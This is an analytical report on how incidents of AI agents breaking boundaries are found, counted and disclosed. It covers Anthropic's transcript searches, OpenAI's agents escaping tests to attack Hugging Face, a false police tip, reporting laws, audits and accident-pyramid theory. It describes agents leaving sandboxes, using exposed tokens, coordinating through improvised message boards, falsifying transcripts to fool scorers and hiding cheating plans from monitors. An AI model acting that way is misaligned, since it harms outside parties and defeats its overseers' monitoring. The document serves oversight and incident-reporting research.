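Anthropic's three searches of its own records show how much *d* can change within a few weeks. For the July search, Anthropic selected about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. There were too many to read and the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it had an AI agent search them. The agent found the three incidents that Anthropic published on 30 July.

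The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned them and found the fourth incident, about seven months after it happened.

The wider search then covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities). A first stage kept the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could carry out a search on this scale.

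The July search found three of the four incidents now known. The wider search found all four, but four incidents are too few to prove much. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about all four before it began the wider search, which may have influenced what it looked for.

The first stage could also miss an agent that broke into Anthropic's own machines without going online, because its transcript might contain no public web address and so never reach the second stage. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they took control of part of the company's research infrastructure.

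Different monitors would also have given different totals for the same transcripts. Anthropic tested several on its three main incidents. The filters against cyber misuse in Claude Fable 5, a later model, would have blocked all three. The filters in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

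### The October disclosures and the false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added more cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

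One of the forms was a police tip line. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that on the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and published its report 11 days after that. The police had received the tip, but the email notifying them of it had gone to spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

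Another form was a visa application. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). An official said none of the applications had gone forward for processing.

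The tip and the visa applications happened before the September report on the 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic discovered the October group only in late September. This doesn't contradict the September result, because the company considers the October cases significantly less severe than its four break-ins. The earlier scan could have missed them in at least two ways. It covered many but not all of the tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so it may not have included the relevant transcripts. Or Claude may have reviewed them and not flagged them because they were too mild to meet the threshold. Either way, the September total of four didn't include every time Claude went out of bounds.

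Even after a complete search, another developer might not have counted the police tip. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from signing in to websites, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that they didn't forbid it to fill in and send a form. Most people would say that inventing a murder witness violates an understood norm, but a company that counted only breaches of explicit rules could argue that no violation had occurred.

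Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That should reduce *N*. Anthropic had earlier searched for incidents and published them, which raised *d* and *p* and immediately lengthened its list of embarrassing incidents.

### What developers disclose

Developers also differ in when and how they disclose the violations they know about. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its investigation to finish. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

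The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the German wiki incident for weeks. If outsiders had not found the posts and the *Journal* had not called Google, both companies' public totals might have stayed lower for longer. The likelihood of disclosure therefore depended partly on whether outsiders investigated.

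A company that delays publishing is not always concealing something. If it publishes after two days, it will get more facts wrong, as Anthropic did in July when it accepted its models' explanation of their own behaviour. But it can warn the owner of an affected system long before it understands why the agent acted as it did.

### A comparison that goes wrong

Comparing rates without accounting for these differences can be misleading. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000, while AISI recorded violations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Dividing the second rate by the first would suggest that agents misbehaved almost 4,000 times as often in AISI's test.

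Both rates are uncertain because they rest on few events. If incidents occur independently, the usual 95% interval for rare events puts the true average behind a count of three between about 0.6 and 8.8. Dividing by 141,006 gives 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. For 10 runs out of 122, a standard formula for proportions gives 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI's runs influenced one another, so the real range for its rate is probably wider.

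The top of Anthropic's range and the bottom of AISI's still differ by a factor of more than 700, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But these intervals allow only for chance, and Anthropic and AISI were counting different things, so the gap does not prove a real difference.

| | Anthropic's first search | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Several hacking benchmarks, many of which may have given agents no reason to leave the test network | Attacks on simulated networks, with a prompt that made some tasks look impossible |
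| Internet access | Left open by mistake; the prompt said there was none | Provided on purpose |
| Models | Claude only | Seven models from more than one developer |
| Unit | Incident, grouped by victim | Run with at least one violation |
| What qualified | Access gained to a real outside system | Failed attempts as well |
| Search | An AI agent looking through about 141,000 transcripts | 122 transcripts from one test |

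The difference in units is the easiest to correct. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, so comparing runs with runs cuts the ratio from about 3,900 to about 1,900. Treating AISI's whole test as one incident and comparing incidents with incidents cuts it to about 390, a tenth of the original ratio.

Internet access could matter more. AISI gave its agents a connection, whereas Anthropic's denominator consists of runs in which it believed Claude *could* have obtained one. If, for example, only one in 100 of those runs had a connection Claude could easily have found, the rest offered little opportunity for this kind of violation, and leaving them out would cut the ratio from 1,900 to 19.

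The search alone is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If it did, Anthropic would have missed more than 99.9% of the affected runs, and its wider search found no sign of this. Differences in tasks and access are more likely explanations, but the published figures don't show how much of the gap each accounts for.

AISI's figures support a narrower comparison. Mythos 5 committed violations in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If the two models were equally prone to violations, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 50. That calculation treats the runs as independent, so it overstates the evidence. Even so, an approximately sevenfold difference in rates within a single test is more informative than a difference of thousands to one between totals from different organisations.

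### How well graders agree

Even identical searches would not give comparable totals if each developer judged severity differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing language models with people. The tracker uses the models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of the same ten incidents. They rated the severity of ten types of harm for each incident, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They also assigned each incident to a risk level under the EU's AI Act and classified its causes and type. They had the same written instructions as the models and could use only the evidence in the reports.

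The researchers used a weighted kappa to measure how well reviewers agreed on severity and the EU risk level. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The reviewers' agreement scored 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, which are conventionally called "fair" and "moderate" agreement. The score for severity means that their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced.

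Agreement was far higher in AuthorizationBench, where a human reviewer and an AI judge gave the same verdict on 97 of 100 runs. A raw percentage isn't directly comparable with a kappa, and the tasks were also different. AuthorizationBench listed the forbidden actions in advance, so the judges only had to decide whether the agent had taken one, whereas the reviewers in MIT's study had to use incomplete reports to judge how serious a harm was. This difference supports the chemical industry's decision to use fixed thresholds for its published tiers.

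Several of the eight language models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, although that level was low. On the EU risk level, four agreed with the reviewers' final answers less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions in five ways, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications. They developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

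A model may be most useful as a common grader. When the researchers ran Opus 4.6 three times on the same incidents, its answers were consistent 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model. If one consistent model graded every developer's incidents, its errors would at least be more alike across companies. When each company grades its own incidents, a lenient company gains an advantage. Graders can also disagree without a commercial motive, as MIT's reviewers did.

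The study used only ten incidents, so reclassifying one moves some of the scores by 10 percentage points. This makes the study weaker evidence for the exact amount of variation in severity ratings than for the claim that they can vary a great deal.

### What the law requires

Legal reporting duties could make *p* more equal by requiring every developer to disclose the same kinds of event. These are the main duties, mostly as Fischer and Presta describe them, with the White House's demand as Curi and colleagues report it:

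| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Take effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay |
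| White House demand | Announced in October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately |

The state deadlines are short, but the definition is narrow. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met it, so a developer could have broken into dozens of servers by accident and still report a total of zero in California.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

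The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category; nobody broke into the wiki or was badly hurt.

The White House's demand is broader. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, declared that reporting was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make the penalties clear. It also did not define "incident", so a cautious company might report every blocked request, while a less cautious one might report nothing until it is sued.

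According to Hoefer, the task force has since put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. In November, its officials recommended easing liability to make companies more willing to disclose (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. A reporting system can aim to help an industry learn from its mistakes or to hold companies accountable for them. Few systems do both, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need several systems, each with one goal.

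Their review helps explain why one agency may not be the right recipient for every report. Regulators usually collect the reports that companies must file by law, while agencies without the power to punish, such as NASA in aviation, tend to run the voluntary systems. A developer might tell such an agency about a blocked break-in attempt that it would not volunteer to a regulator.

A duty to disclose usually starts only when a company knows about an incident. The Next Web makes this point about Anthropic's search, which it describes as a detailed account of how expensive knowing is. Strict disclosure laws can raise the share of known incidents that a company discloses (*p*) without affecting the share of incidents it finds (*d*). They could also lower *d*, because each incident a company finds may now bring a reporting deadline, a letter from a regulator and bad press. A company that never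 searches avoids these consequences, at least until an outsider notices an incident.

### Company standards and the SAFE proposal

Each developer has had to choose its own rules for events that the law doesn't clearly cover. After the wiki episode, OpenAI complained that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment and said it was "past time" to define one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The company had already published a governance framework in May explaining how its safety practices fit California's law and the EU's code. But the law and the code mainly concern severe risks, which are far more serious than an agent posting on a wiki.

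OpenAI's voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out which examples the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will include. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic has also promised a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

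Developers now have standards, but they still lack a common one. Readers can't use OpenAI's six reports and Anthropic's four categories to judge which company's models behaved better, because OpenAI chose its six as examples under its own rules and Anthropic doesn't state how many cases each category contains. OpenAI has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, which would create a shared reporting trigger for at least one kind of event.

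A proposal called SAFE would standardise the evidence companies keep after a reportable event, but not what makes an event reportable. TinyFish (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations back it. Companies would keep nine kinds of evidence, including the prompts, the tools the agent used, its permissions, and any human approvals of its actions. These records would help one grader check another's work, which is hard to do from a press release.

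TinyFish argues that a list of required evidence also determines which events institutions recognize. If a company keeps no record of an agent's permissions, an investigator may be unable to show that the agent exceeded them. The event may then go uncounted, even though poor records are a sign of weak safeguards.

SAFE also gives companies little reason to report. In August 2026 it was still a draft open for comments. Reports would go to the alliance behind it instead of an independent body. Removing names was a design principle that hadn't yet been implemented, and companies that disclosed had no legal protection. Aviation's voluntary system sends reports to an independent body, removes names and offers legal protection, although that protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

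SAFE's backers rely instead on the existing habit of sharing threat information in cybersecurity. That habit may be less helpful here, because a developer that reports a violation by its own agent is disclosing a fault in its product rather than warning others about a hacker's misconduct.

### What outside checks add

An outside investigator can affect the count before reading any transcripts. If Anthropic had not been preparing material for METR, it might have left the fourth incident in its logs and continued to report three.

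The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two parties can extend it. The wider period matters for a count because an investigator who sees only the incidents a company has already found can correct the descriptions of those incidents but can't find out how many others there are.

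On 20 October, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review did not audit incident counts, but it gives outsiders a reason to think that *d* was lower than it looked, which they could not have learned from the counts themselves.

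The two companies with the most reported incidents have since let assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

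METR is on both companies' lists of assessors, so it is unusually well placed to apply one definition and one search method to both sets of logs, if the companies allow it. Their terms differ, however. If one company lets its assessors publish a number and the other redacts it, the public comparison will be no better than before.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that such contracts give developers too much influence over the scope and timing of outside assessments. They propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access to private information and less reliance on company statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

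An auditor at the lower levels could still learn a good deal about *d*. For example, it could add 100 invented transcripts with known violations to a developer's records, without telling the people running the search which ones they were. If the search found 80 of them, *d* would be about 80%. If it also found 40 real violations, that would imply about 50 real violations in total.

The planted violations would have to resemble real ones, because an agent that says it is breaking into a bank is much easier to catch than one that, like Mythos 5, explains for hours that the internet is a simulation. The result would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. An 80% detection rate from July might not apply to a new model in October, even if the developer still used the same monitor.

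## Whether minor violations warn of severe ones

Most boundary violations by AI agents are minor, and searches are most likely to miss the minor ones. How much these omissions matter depends on whether minor violations predict severe ones. If agents that post on a stranger's wiki are more likely to break into a company's systems later, developers should look hard for wiki posts. Otherwise, the posts are mostly a nuisance, and staff could better spend the time preventing break-ins.

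### The accident pyramid

The chemical industry's tiers are based on the assumption that minor events are connected to severe ones. AIChE (2016), the engineers' institute that CCPS belongs to, draws the tiers as a pyramid with major accidents at the top. It writes that an increase in the frequency of low-consequence events "might be an indicator that a higher-consequence event is imminent", but gives no data for this.

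The idea that minor incidents warn of severe ones dates from the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two claims in Heinrich's theory. The first is that small events outnumber large ones in a stable ratio. The second is that the two share causes, so a company that removes the causes of its small events will also have fewer deaths. The second claim could be true even if the ratio is not stable.

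Heinrich's ratio of 29 minor injuries to each major one can't be checked, because his original data are lost. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes a later pyramid with 10 minor injuries for each major one. Yorio and Moore cite several studies that found a proportional ratio of some kind, but also one in healthcare that found no fixed ratio. A ratio for AI agents would be even more arbitrary, because the count at the bottom of the pyramid depends on how finely a log divides the agents' activity. Hugging Face's log, for example, had 17,000 events for one break-in.

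The evidence on shared causes is mixed too. Yorio and Moore cite one study in which minor and severe accidents had different causes and another in which the causes were consistent. Both could be right, since the answer should depend on which minor events a company counts.

BP's Texas City refinery is the standard example. A low injury rate had reassured its managers, but other small events were more relevant to the later explosion. According to the CSB's final report, the unit that exploded had already had eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack, and the liquid in the tower that eventually overflowed had risen too high during most start-ups. The refinery hadn't investigated these events. Counting them might have given warning of the explosion, which counting minor injuries did not.

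### What happened at 24,910 mines

Some of the largest tests of the theory use data from American mines, which must report injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal regulator. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. They tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a fatal event there the next, after adjusting for the hours employees worked.

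Each additional near miss raised the odds of a fatal event by 3%, each injury that led to missed workdays by 2%, and each milder reportable injury by 4%. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect, which fits poorly with a theory in which the events just below the top of the pyramid should be the most informative. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths the following year, though with important caveats.

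These effects are real but small. Ten extra near misses would raise the odds of a fatal event by about 34%. If a mine's usual risk were 1 in 500 a year, it would rise to about 1 in 370. A manager who took ten extra near misses as a sign of an imminent death would nearly always be wrong. But an inspector responsible for 1,000 mines could still use near-miss counts to decide which to visit first.

The near misses in this study were also fairly serious. The regulator's list includes unplanned explosions, roof falls, floods, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. The study therefore supports counting events that could have killed someone, but it provides much less evidence about trivial ones.

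Another difficulty is that the statistical models adjusted for hours but not for the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines produced sand and gravel, and 18% produced coal. If underground coal mines have more roof falls and more deaths than gravel pits every year, near misses would predict deaths across the whole sample even if they never indicated that a particular mine was becoming more dangerous. Similarly, minor violations by AI agents might show which AI model is riskier without showing when it is about to commit a severe violation.

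Deaths also predicted near misses, which mines reported 67% more often in the year after a fatal event. The count may have risen because conditions worsened, or because a death made people at the mine more careful and more willing to report them.

Even the pyramid's shape depends on how researchers define severity. In an interview in ISHN's *The safety triangle*, a researcher on the 2018 study said that the effect of an incident declined steadily with severity when they measured severity by working days lost, but not when they used the regulator's categories.

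Mines are an imperfect substitute for chemical plants, but the chemical industry's shared data are too limited to settle the question. The annual survey by API (2022) collects data only on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. Researchers could use it to test whether Tier 2 events predict Tier 1 events, but they would need each company's private records to test whether Tier 3 events do.

### Precursor analysis

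Since 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to assess events one at a time, rather than waiting for small ones to accumulate. For each event, it estimates how probable severe damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. Workers' broken wrists don't count, however many there are, because they don't lead to core damage.

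A single event can be a strong warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the core melted.

To calculate the probability, analysts treat equipment that failed during the event as failed and assign the usual chance of failure to equipment that worked, because it might fail next time.

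The same calculation works for agents if the steps towards a severe violation are known. Suppose an agent has to get past four barriers to break into an outside company. The sandbox fails once in 100 attempts, the network filter once in 20, the live monitor once in 5 and the company's own security once in 10. These numbers are invented, and multiplying those for the barriers that remained gives the probability of a break-in:

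| Event | Barriers that remained | Probability of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to leave the sandbox and fails | All four | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 |
| It leaves the sandbox, but the filter stops it | Filter, monitor, company's security | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 |
| It reaches the internet and reads a public page | Monitor, company's security | 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 50 |
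| It does the same while the monitor is off | Company's security | 1 in 10 |

None of these events causes harm, and all four could be Tier 3 in the illustrative tiers for agents. But the last is 10,000 times as likely as the first to become a break-in. If a developer recorded 1,000 failed attempts to leave the sandbox and one event of the last kind, that event would account for about 90% of the expected break-ins. A count of minor violations would give it the same weight as each failed attempt.

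Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. An agent skilled enough to get out of a sandbox is probably better than average at getting through a filter. If its chance of getting through the filter were 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 20, the probability of the second event in the table would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, doubt that anyone can do this kind of calculation for loss of control. Nobody has an established way to divide the path into steps, no catastrophe has happened that could calibrate the numbers, and tests of what agents tend to do are immature. These are good reasons to distrust an estimate of the chance that AI systems escape human control altogether, but weaker reasons to distrust an estimate for a break-in at one company. Agents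 broke into companies about ten times in the incidents of 2026, and investigators have documented many of the steps.

### The signs OpenAI saw from May to July

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of whether minor violations warn of severe ones, because OpenAI has published what its agents did in the two months before it. This table uses the illustrative tiers, on the assumption that a developer's internal systems count.

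| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose task needed files from the internet tried to get out through an internal software server and failed | 3 |
| 12 May | An agent left a note on the server asking others for a file it couldn't reach | 3 |
| 13 May | Other agents found such notes and began adding their own, which created the first message board | 3 |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server, and others used strangers' exposed access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face | 2 |
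| 26 June to 4 July | Agents took administrator rights over the server, and their activity eventually knocked it offline | 2 |
| 11 July | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers | 1 |

This looks much like the pyramid. The early events also shared causes with the break-in, including tasks the agents couldn't complete properly and a server they could all reach.

OpenAI noticed some of the signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents in the ExploitGym test that were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the outage on 4 July, the company found that agents had taken over the server. It removed the shared password, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on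 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. The technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have" done so.

A count in June would have shown different things depending on what OpenAI counted. In a later review of one of the training runs behind the main model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during training, so a count of probing would have been a better warning than the total number of unauthorised messages.

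Precursor analysis would have given a mixed result as well. With the invented probabilities above, the chance of a severe event at OpenAI would have been 1 in 50 or worse once agents reached the internet on 26 May, which is reason enough to stop a test. But the note of 12 May would probably have scored close to zero, even though the message board turned out to be what let hundreds of agents attack together. The method covers only known paths to a severe event, and few people in May would have thought of one that began with an agent asking for a missing file.

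Hindsight also makes the sequence look more predictable than it was. Someone who starts with the break-in and works backwards will find the signs that preceded it and overlook similar signs that no break-in followed. OpenAI's agents also swapped messages on the German wiki, and nobody has reported that they broke into it. A fair test would take every improvised message board and count how many were followed by an attack. OpenAI could do this with its own records but hasn't published a count.

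The minor violations may also have helped to cause the severe one. The model that drove the break-in was still in training when the first board appeared, and that training reinforced some of its rule-breaking. An agent that succeeds by breaking a small rule during training may become more likely to break a larger one. This is a reason to act on minor violations during training even if they turn out not to predict severe ones.

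### Whether agents are more careful when more is at stake

Agents might break small rules freely and still behave well when the consequences are serious, just as a person who jaywalks may never consider robbing a bank. Minor violations would then be poor predictors of severe ones.

The BACKDROP benchmark gives some evidence on whether minor violations warn of severe ones. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 simulated tasks involving apps for email, payments and the like, and planted up to four hazards in each. The first is a message from somebody other than the user that contradicts the user's instructions. For example, the user asks the agent to set a specific new password, and then a contact emails to say that the agent should use a different one. The second is an instruction, placed in a record, to do something unrelated. The third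 is a request to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve. The fourth is an error that leaves it unclear whether an action such as a payment went through, so an agent that tries again without checking may pay twice.

Lia and Dipta classified each planted request by what it put at stake. These are the average shares of runs, across 16 models, in which the agent did the wrong thing:

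| What the agent did | Reversible change | Message sent or data deleted | Money or credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed someone other than the user | 45.9% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| Followed text planted in a record | 16.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Mishandled an unclear error | 43.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% |

Agents obeyed the wrong person about as often when money or credentials were at stake as when they could easily undo the change. On this evidence, a developer whose agent accepts unauthorised changes to calendar entries should expect it to accept unauthorised changes to payments too. AuthorizationBench's paired tasks similarly showed no clear difference between forbidden actions that did direct harm and those that didn't.

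The other hazards don't follow the same pattern. When the stakes were higher, agents were somewhat less likely to follow planted text but more likely to mishandle an error. They obeyed the wrong person least often in the middle category, which neither caution nor indifference to the stakes explains well. Nearly all requests involving other apps were in the middle category, so they can't be compared by stakes. The three categories also contain different tasks, which may account for some of the differences.

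The differences between kinds of violation are a bigger problem for the pyramid. When all the hazards were present, Claude Fable 5.1 followed planted text in only 0.3% of runs but changed something in an app outside its task in 33%. For Qwen3.5 122B, a much weaker model, the figures were 9.6% and 5.8%. Which model looks far safer therefore depends on which kind of violation is counted. Stronger models also see more of the planted requests because they read more of the apps' content, which explains part of the difference in changes to other apps.

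As at Texas City, the count of one kind of small event can be low while the risk of another kind of event is high. A developer that wants early warning of break-ins would do better to count attempts to get around network restrictions than prompt injections or false claims of success.

### Where agents differ from chemical plants

If violations fall after a developer adds a barrier, the agents may have stopped trying, or they may have moved to a route that nobody is watching. The fixes OpenAI made on 5 and 6 July closed the routes its agents had been using, and the agents found others within about a day. A chemical plant doesn't adapt in this way, so a stronger valve there normally means fewer leaks. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis has worked best for systems that don't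 learn or adapt.

Copies of an agent also tend to fail together. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Heinrich's pyramid has 300 harmless incidents for each major injury, whereas the message board had fewer than two agents for each one that joined the attack.

Minor events are less useful as warnings when agents copy each other. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 1 in 50 chance of attacking a company. If they act independently, a test of all 50 will produce one attack on average, and there is a 64% chance of at least one. If they all do whatever the first one does, the average is still one attack per test, but on average 49 tests out of 50 will produce none and the other will produce 50. A developer could run the test 20 times, see no attacks, and conclude that its agents were safe. Nuclear engineers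 call this problem common-cause failure and adjust their calculations for it, but AI agents, unlike the valves in a reactor, can also influence each other by sending messages.

AI developers also have much less time to learn from small events than mine operators do. The mining study used one year's incidents to predict the next year's deaths, and a mine changes little from year to year. OpenAI's main model was in training in May and attacked Hugging Face in July. In Anthropic's Siren test, Mythos 5.2 misused what it found outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, two versions earlier. A ratio of minor to severe violations calculated for Mythos 5 may already be useless for its successors.

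Unlike leaking pipes, agents can also conceal events. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them, all on a small scale. The falsifications were meant to fool the program that would score the agents' work, and the investigators saw no sign of attempts to deceive humans. OpenAI adds that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The count was therefore probably sound this time, but a developer can't assume that future agents won't change those logs.

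The developer can also make the signs disappear by accident. Suppose it penalises agents in training whenever a monitor catches them leaving notes for one another. They may learn to work alone, or they may learn to leave notes that the monitor doesn't recognise. The count falls in both cases, so the developer may not know whether the agents have stopped leaving notes. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to keep those plans out of its written reasoning and went on cheating.

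As a precaution, a developer could train against violations that one monitor finds and use a second monitor only for counting. If the first monitor's count falls while the second's stays the same, the training has probably hidden the behaviour instead of removing it.

### Whether to count events or check the safeguards

Systems-safety researchers have a more basic objection to the pyramid. They see an accident as a loss of control over the limits that keep a system safe. Barrett and colleagues point out that this can happen while every component works as intended. A count of component failures would miss the danger in such cases.

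A company might keep a list of commands that its agents can run without approval and add five harmless-looking ones each week. After a year, the list would be 260 commands longer. Some actions that were violations at the start would now be allowed, so the number of violations may fall while the safeguards get weaker.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for problems of this kind by analysing a generic AI company, pieced together from public documents, that uses agents to write its own code. At this company, reviewers check each code change separately, but nobody checks their combined effect. A monitor may take 30 minutes to report, which could be too late if the agent works quickly. The documents name someone who can approve wider use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can restrict it. Real companies may have filled these gaps without saying so publicly, but any gap that remains would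 not appear in a count of violations until an agent exploited it.

A supporter of the tiers can reply that this is what Tier 4 is for. Examples of Tier 4 measures in API's training slides include whether a plant completes its emergency drills and whether staff follow the required review before changing equipment or procedures. A company using agents could track how many commands it had added to its list without such a review. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues note in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* that people increasingly define safety as the capacity to control critical hazards instead of the absence of harm. Tier 4 tries to measure something close to that capacity.

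There is some evidence that such measures predict accidents. Yorio and colleagues describe a study of 28 offshore oil and gas installations in which workers' views of safety at their site predicted incidents over the next 12 months. The previous year's incidents also predicted the workers' views, so the relationship ran in both directions, as it did between near misses and deaths in mines.

OpenAI's incident supports the reply. By July, the company was using AI monitors to read the reasoning of agents in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before testing resumed on 7 July, anyone at OpenAI could have checked and found that no ExploitGym runs had this monitoring, without waiting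 for a violation.

But Tier 4 covers only the safeguards someone thought to list, and it often measures whether people carried out a check, not whether they drew the right conclusion. On 27 June, OpenAI's tool raised an alert, and staff investigated and correctly identified the message board. A measure such as "share of alerts investigated" would have counted this as a success, although the decision to let the test continue was a mistake.

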